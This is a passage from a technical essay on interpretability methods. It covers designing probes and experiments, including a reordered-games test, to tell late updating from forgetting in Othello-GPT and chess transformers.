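Kim and Kothari measured the delay between the evidence and the question in tokens and in events that changed the simulated world. For two of their three models, they required at least 4,096 tokens and at least 16 events. The two counts can differ because a long description adds many tokens without changing the world. DeltaNet updates its memory at every token, so for that model the token count is also the number of memory updates during the delay.

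Adding the delayed questions to ordinary next-token training improved results on BABILong, a benchmark that places simple reasoning questions in long texts. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 31.1% for LaCT, a model whose memory is a small network, and from 22.6% to 27.2% for RWKV-7, another recurrent design. DeltaNet's gain of 1.3 points was within the range of chance. DeltaNet improved more at tracking variables through texts of about 4,000 tokens, from 8.0% to 22.4%. But it had scored 18.0% before either kind of extra training, so most of that gain reversed the harm from training on the event logs alone.

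These gains might not come from the delay. The extra questions also taught the models how to answer and when to stop. Kim and Kothari report mixed results from varying the timing, and they don't give separate scores for retention and revision, so it is unclear whether the models became better at keeping unchanged facts, replacing outdated ones, or both.

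## How to probe over time so that the explanations can be told apart

Li and colleagues analyzed the age of a square together with only one other variable, the width of the probe. Their curve therefore combines early and late boards, empty and occupied squares, and outdated answers and guesses. Anyone with the public model can separate these, although several obvious ways of doing so fail in Othello.

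### Age, move number and contents

Splitting the age curve by move number holds the stage of the game fixed. If old squares are harder to read than middle-aged ones on boards from the same move, the difficulty of late boards can't be the reason. If the difference disappears, forgetting isn't needed to explain the curve.

One ambiguity remains however much data there is. A square's age $k$ is the current move $t$ minus the move $c$ at which the square last changed. Suppose accuracy changes steadily with all three:

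$$\alpha t+\beta k+\gamma c=(\alpha+\gamma)\,t+(\beta-\gamma)\,k.$$

The data determine only the two combinations on the right. A steady decline with age could mean that records fade, or that the model recorded early changes less well. Demographers have the same problem when they try to separate the effects of age, year and year of birth. This ambiguity affects only steady trends, so a drop confined to age 0 at every move number would still be evidence of late updating.

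Probe accuracy over time should be plotted separately for empty and occupied squares. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on chess games and probed them for the piece on each square. In a model trained on 10 million random games, the probe was right on 95.5% of all squares, but on 88.1% of squares that held a piece or that the probe took to hold one. With 500,000 training games, the figures were 84.2% and 60.1%. Accuracy on pieces fell as games went on, but overall accuracy stayed high because captures empty the board. An Othello board fills up, so a probe that is better at empty squares will seem to get worse late in the game even if it reads discs equally well throughout. Balogh and Jelasity tried giving pieces up to 20 times more weight in training, but this helped only slightly, and reporting the two kinds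 of square separately is simpler and safer.

Discs also need to be split by owner. Relative labels alternate with age, so this requires one curve for even ages and one for odd ages. A gap between the curves would suggest that the probe is biased towards one label, while a rise or fall in both would not.

### One probe for all ages or one for each

A researcher can train one probe on squares of every age and then score it separately at each age. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* uses this approach on brain recordings. Its classifiers learn from all the trials and are then scored separately on subsets such as the beginnings and ends of words. Alternatively, a researcher can train a separate probe for each age, which can pick up a code that exists only at that age. If separate probes succeed where the shared one fails, the model still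 has the state but represents it differently.

A probe fitted to a single step has less data to learn from than one shared across steps. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two designs on a language model that fills in a text over a series of steps. At the final step, the shared probe identified parts of speech with 60.2% accuracy, and the probe fitted only to that step reached 58.6%.

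Separate probes have a worse problem in Othello, where a probe trained only on just-changed discs can score 100% by always answering "yours". A shared probe can partly learn the same shortcut. Absolute labels don't help, because whose turn it is determines the colour. The safest choice is to train on older discs, where both answers occur, and test on just-changed ones.

### Training at one moment and testing at another

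Neuroscientists use this kind of transfer test to find out how a brain holds information over time. As King and Dehaene (2014) describe in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, they train a classifier at each moment and test it at every moment, which gives a square table of scores with training time on one axis and testing time on the other. The diagonal, where the two times are the same, is the ordinary curve of accuracy over time.

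King and Dehaene simulated several processes that look alike on the diagonal but differ in the full table of training and testing times. If one group of neurons stays active, a classifier trained at any moment works at all the others, and the high scores fill a square. If activity passes along a chain of groups, each classifier works only briefly, and the high scores form a narrow band along the diagonal. In one experiment, classifiers could tell an unexpected sound from a repeated one between about 100 and 400 milliseconds after the sound. No single classifier worked for that whole period, so the brain's code for the surprise kept changing.

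Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) brought the method to language models in *Under the Hood*. They studied how an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, keeps track of whether a verb should be singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet near here are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the distracting noun "cabinet". Their sentences had this layout, with the subject at step 0, the distracting noun at step 3 and the verb at step 6.

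Giulianelli and colleagues first trained probes that were shared across all words. Accuracy was highest around the subject and the verb and lower in between. The network usually chose the right verb, so it must have kept the information even where the lower accuracy suggested forgetting. When they trained a separate probe at each step, the probes from steps 1 to 5 worked well on one another's activations, while those from the subject and the verb transferred poorly. They conclude that the network has a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" code for the words that follow. This change of code explains at least part of the drop in accuracy.

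In sentences where the network chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the first two steps, before the distracting noun. After that noun, their accuracy fell below chance. A probe with two possible answers can't be wrong more than half the time, beyond chance variation, unless it is picking up some information, most likely the number of the distracting noun. Giulianelli and colleagues instead take the result to mean that no information about number remained.

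For Othello-GPT, the equivalent test would be to train a probe on discs aged 6 and 7, then apply it to discs aged 0 and 1 and to discs aged 20 and 21. Grouping neighbouring ages ensures that each group includes both "mine" and "yours" discs, so the probe can be scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random "mine" disc above a random "yours" disc. King and Dehaene prefer this measure because a classifier tested at a different time from the one it was trained on may put every case in one category, which distorts accuracy.

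*The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant* states that if a classifier trained at one time also works at another, this suggests that similar groups of neurons are active at both times. If two classifiers each work only at their own time, the groups differ. In a transformer, successful transfer shows only that two columns use the same code.

Transfer that works better in one direction can't show whether a signal is growing or fading, because findings conflict on which direction works better. In King and Dehaene's simulations, training on a strong signal and testing on a weak one works better than the reverse. *Stimulus Feature-Specific Information Flow Along the Columnar Cortical Microcircuit* reports the opposite. It is better to measure the signal's strength directly at each age.

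### Age and layer

Probing at each combination of age and layer separates a delay within one column from a delay across moves, but training a separate probe at each layer could hide a change in encoding between layers. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) tests for such a change by training one classifier on layers 20 to 31 of a language model and testing it on each of layers 0 to 19. As a control, it also probes the activations from before the words that determine the answer, where accuracy should be, and was, at chance. A similar control in Othello would probe column 19 for the owner that a disc will have after move 20. Accuracy may be above chance because some flips are easy to predict, but it gives a baseline for how accurately a probe reads the flip in column 20.

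### Which wrong answer the probe gives

A late update and lost information should produce different mistakes. If the model hasn't yet recorded a change, the probe should give the previous state. If the activations contain nothing about the square, a trained probe will predict the square's most common state. *When Context Changes* sorts language models' answers in a similar way, into current values, old values, values of another variable and anything else.

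How well this works depends on the change:

| Change | A late update gives | Lost information gives |
|---|---|---|
| Othello: a player fills an empty square | Empty | The commonest state of that square at that stage |
| Othello: a disc flips | The old owner | Either owner about equally often, if the probe knows the square is filled |
| Chess: a queen takes a rook | A rook | Empty, since most squares are |
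| Chess: a queen moves to an empty square | Empty | Empty |

Captures are therefore the best test in chess, and ordinary moves provide little evidence about the destination square. Flips in Othello are harder to use because a disc has only two possible owners, so a guess gives the old one half the time. But if a probe at some layer is wrong on clearly more than half of the just-flipped discs, it must be reading their old owner. The probe's confidence also helps, since an outdated record should give confident wrong answers, while missing information should give probabilities near 50%.

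When labels are relative to the current player, "the previous state" is ambiguous, because the model may or may not have updated whose turn it is. If the model's whole board is one move old, including the turn, a probe would still read flipped discs correctly, since they are "yours" both before and after the move, but it would misread almost all the other discs. If the model updates the turn but misses the flips, the probe would make the opposite mistakes. The analysis should therefore first translate the old board into the current player's point of view.

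Training a probe on the current board and checking whether its mistakes match the previous board is more informative than training it on the previous board.

A model's mistakes allow a similar check. Balogh and Jelasity had their chess models play an opponent that chose legal moves to make the board probe as inaccurate as possible. When a model replied with an illegal move, they checked whether that move was legal on the board the probe decoded. For models trained on the largest datasets, at most 19% of the illegal moves were legal on that board, so errors in the decoded board explain few of them. They conclude that the probed board has little causal role in most of their chess models, which is a reason to check outputs as well as probes.

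A test for late updating would check whether each illegal move was legal on the real board one move earlier. Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 games from Othello-GPT, and 115 of them contained an illegal move. If the model's representation of the board often lagged by one move, many of these illegal moves should be legal for the same player on the earlier board.

### Where to read a change that spans several tokens

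An Othello move is a single token, so a probe can read the board at only one point after each move. In Balogh and Jelasity's work, a chess move takes two or three tokens. The move e2e4 has one token for each square, and a pawn that reaches the last rank needs a third token for the piece it becomes. After the token for e2, the input doesn't yet show where the pawn will go. If a probe were scored at that point against the board after the full move, its errors would look like slow updating.

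They therefore trained and tested their probes only at the last token of each move, reasoning that the model can't complete the move before then. They used a separate program to find those tokens. This removes a false delay, but it also prevents them from seeing whether the model clears e2 before it processes the destination. A study of updating could probe every token of the move and report results for the starting square and the destination separately.

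In ordinary text, the token position a researcher probes can matter even after the event is complete. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes probes that distinguish short-term choices from long-term ones. The probes first read the final line break of the chat format, which is the same in every prompt, so any information it holds about the choice came through attention. Moving the probe to the last token of the choice itself raised accuracy from about 93% to 99.2%. A researcher who treated the two positions as two moments in time might have mistaken this difference for forgetting.

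Reading at the word that states a fact has the opposite risk. Dokme and Heck looked at 304 points in dialogues where a user changed a detail, such as a time. Across eight models, probes read the old value with 86.8–89.8% accuracy where the user first mentioned it, and the new value with 88.5–94.1% accuracy where the user introduced it. These high scores don't show whether the model represents which value is current. To test that, the probe has to read a position after both mentions, ideally one that the researcher chose before seeing the scores.

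### Measuring change without labels

Cao and colleagues tried a measure that needs no labels, the distance that Othello-GPT's activations move from one column to the next. Let $z_t$ be the activation after the sixth layer at move $t$. The *step length* is

$$d_t=\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert.$$

They compared each step with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of steps at the same move in legal games, and reversed the sign so that a short step gets a high score: $g_t=-(d_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$. Their detector then compares the four steps from move $t$ onwards with the four before it:

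$$S_t=\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{2}}\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}g_{t+i}-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}g_{t-i}\right),\qquad m=4.$$

A sudden run of unusually short steps suggests an illegal move. A detector based on this signal ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time (an AUROC of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5). It did better on moves to empty squares that captured nothing (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). At the best threshold, it correctly identified 66% of illegal moves and 68% of legal ones. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.94, so the activations contain far more information about legality than their step length does.

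Cao and colleagues measured steps in the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active features in a large dictionary. The score rose to about 0.75 for the best of the eight types they tried.

Illegal moves may produce short steps because a move that captures nothing leaves the model fewer changes to record. If so, steps in legal games should be longer when a move flips more discs. The low score for occupied squares suggests that this explanation is incomplete, since a move to an occupied square needn't flip any discs either.

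Step length can't date the update of a particular square, because it adds up everything that differs between two columns, including whose turn it is. A more specific measure would follow one disc. Let $u$ be the probe's direction from "yours" to "mine" for that square, and let $q_t$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. Then

$$\Delta_t=q_t\,u^\top z_t-q_{t-1}\,u^\top z_{t-1}$$

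is the change in how strongly the activations represent the disc as black. If the model updates promptly, nearly all of the change should come in the column where the disc flips. If it updates late, some should come in the columns after that.

### Slow and fast features

Sparse autoencoders can make a model appear to forget. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that the usual training method assumes that positions are independent of each other and that each needs about the same number of features. In the two language models they examined, the activations became more complex as the text went on. The same could happen in Othello, where each move adds a disc. An autoencoder with a fixed number of active features might then leave out some squares late in the game that the activations still represent.

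Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new:

$$x_t=x_{p,t}+x_{n,t}.$$

An attention step computes the predictable part $x_{p,t}$ from earlier positions. A sparse autoencoder then describes what is left, $x_{n,t}$. Lubana and colleagues trained this on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. To test it, they divided the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing halves and measured how similar each set of features was to each half, on a scale from 0 to 1:

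| Features | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard autoencoders therefore mostly follow what has just changed. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable features were much more similar for two words from the same event than for two words from different events. The new features and the standard autoencoders' features showed little similarity in either case.

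Applied to Othello-GPT, the method should put a disc's flip in the new part when it happens and in the predictable part afterward. If the flip kept appearing in the new part for several moves, that would suggest late updating. Labels relative to the player to move complicate this, because an untouched disc would seem to change with every turn. The attention step could avoid the problem by predicting each column from earlier columns with the same player to move. Lubana and colleagues did not test the method on Othello.

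### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for a linear probe with relative labels, except where it says otherwise.

| Explanation | Just changed | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model updates late and forgets | Previous state, even after the top layers | Correct | More errors than for middle-aged squares on the same board, tending towards the commonest state |
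| Labels and easy guesses shape the curve | Errors mainly with weak probes and absolute labels | Correct | No extra errors on the same board; empty squares and stable discs raise the average |
| The model rebuilds the board from earlier columns | Old owner in low layers, correct in higher ones | Correct, with some reliance on the column of the last change | Correct, perhaps less clearly; no single earlier column matters much |
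| Errors build up late in the game | No worse than other squares at the same move | No worse than other squares at the same move | More errors only because old squares come from late boards |
| The model works out mainly what the next move needs | Depends on whether the square affects the next move | Same | Same |

More than one row can be true. The model might rebuild its board at each move and also make more errors late in the game.

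### An experiment with reordered games

The cleanest comparison would keep the board exactly the same and change only the age of a disc. Othello allows this because different orders of play can lead to the same position. Here are two openings, with Black making the first, third and fifth moves:

- F4, D3, C6, D6, C5
- F4, D3, C5, D6, C6

Both sequences are legal and end in the same position with White to move. The disc on C6 has age 2 after the first sequence and age 0 after the second. If a probe reads C6 more accurately after one sequence than after the other, the difference can't come from the contents of the board, the move number or the player to move.

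The full experiment would run as follows:

1. Generate new random games, with each of the four opening moves equally common. The public collection that Cao and colleagues used is cut short, so one opening makes up 10.8% of its games instead of 25%. Leave out games with a pass before the test position.
2. In each game, swap two moves by the same player and replay it. Keep the pair if every move is still legal, nobody has to pass and the boards match after some move $t$ between 20 and 45. Use equal numbers of pairs at each $t$.
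3. Choose a disc whose last change came at different times in the two versions. Compare age 0 with ages 6–12, and ages 6–12 with ages 20 and over. Ages within a pair will differ by an even number, so the disc has the same label in both. Report flipped discs separately from newly placed ones, because the latest token directly gives the location of a new disc.
4. Train one linear probe per layer on other games, using relative labels and discs aged 2 or more. For each test disc, record the log-odds of the correct owner over the other one, and whether any error is the previous state.
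5. Compare the model's predictions for the two versions, especially for moves that are legal only because of the chosen disc. The model learned from random games, so its ideal predictions depend only on the board and should be identical.
6. For discs aged 1 or more, block attention from the test column to the column where the disc last changed, and measure how much the log-odds fall. As a control, block a nearby column with the same player to move instead.

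Swaps between distant moves will be rarer, because every move in between must stay legal, so the oldest group may require reordering more than two moves. The groups also need to be large, because Cao and colleagues' linear probes misread only about 0.5% of squares after the seventh layer. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 4,700 discs per group. Comparing log-odds should reveal smaller differences with fewer discs. Fitting the probes takes little computation, since Cao and colleagues could fit each one in minutes on one GPU.

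If the probe still showed the old owner of just-changed discs after the top layers, and the predicted moves also fit the old owner, the model would be updating late. If the old owner appeared only in lower layers, the delay would be part of how the model computes the board within one column. Weaker probe readings for old discs than for middle-aged ones on identical boards would support some form of forgetting, and the attention test would help show whether the forgetting comes from how the model gathers information from earlier columns. If neither the probe nor the predictions differed between the two versions at any age, the 2022 curve would have to come from the labels, the mix of squares or the stage of the game.
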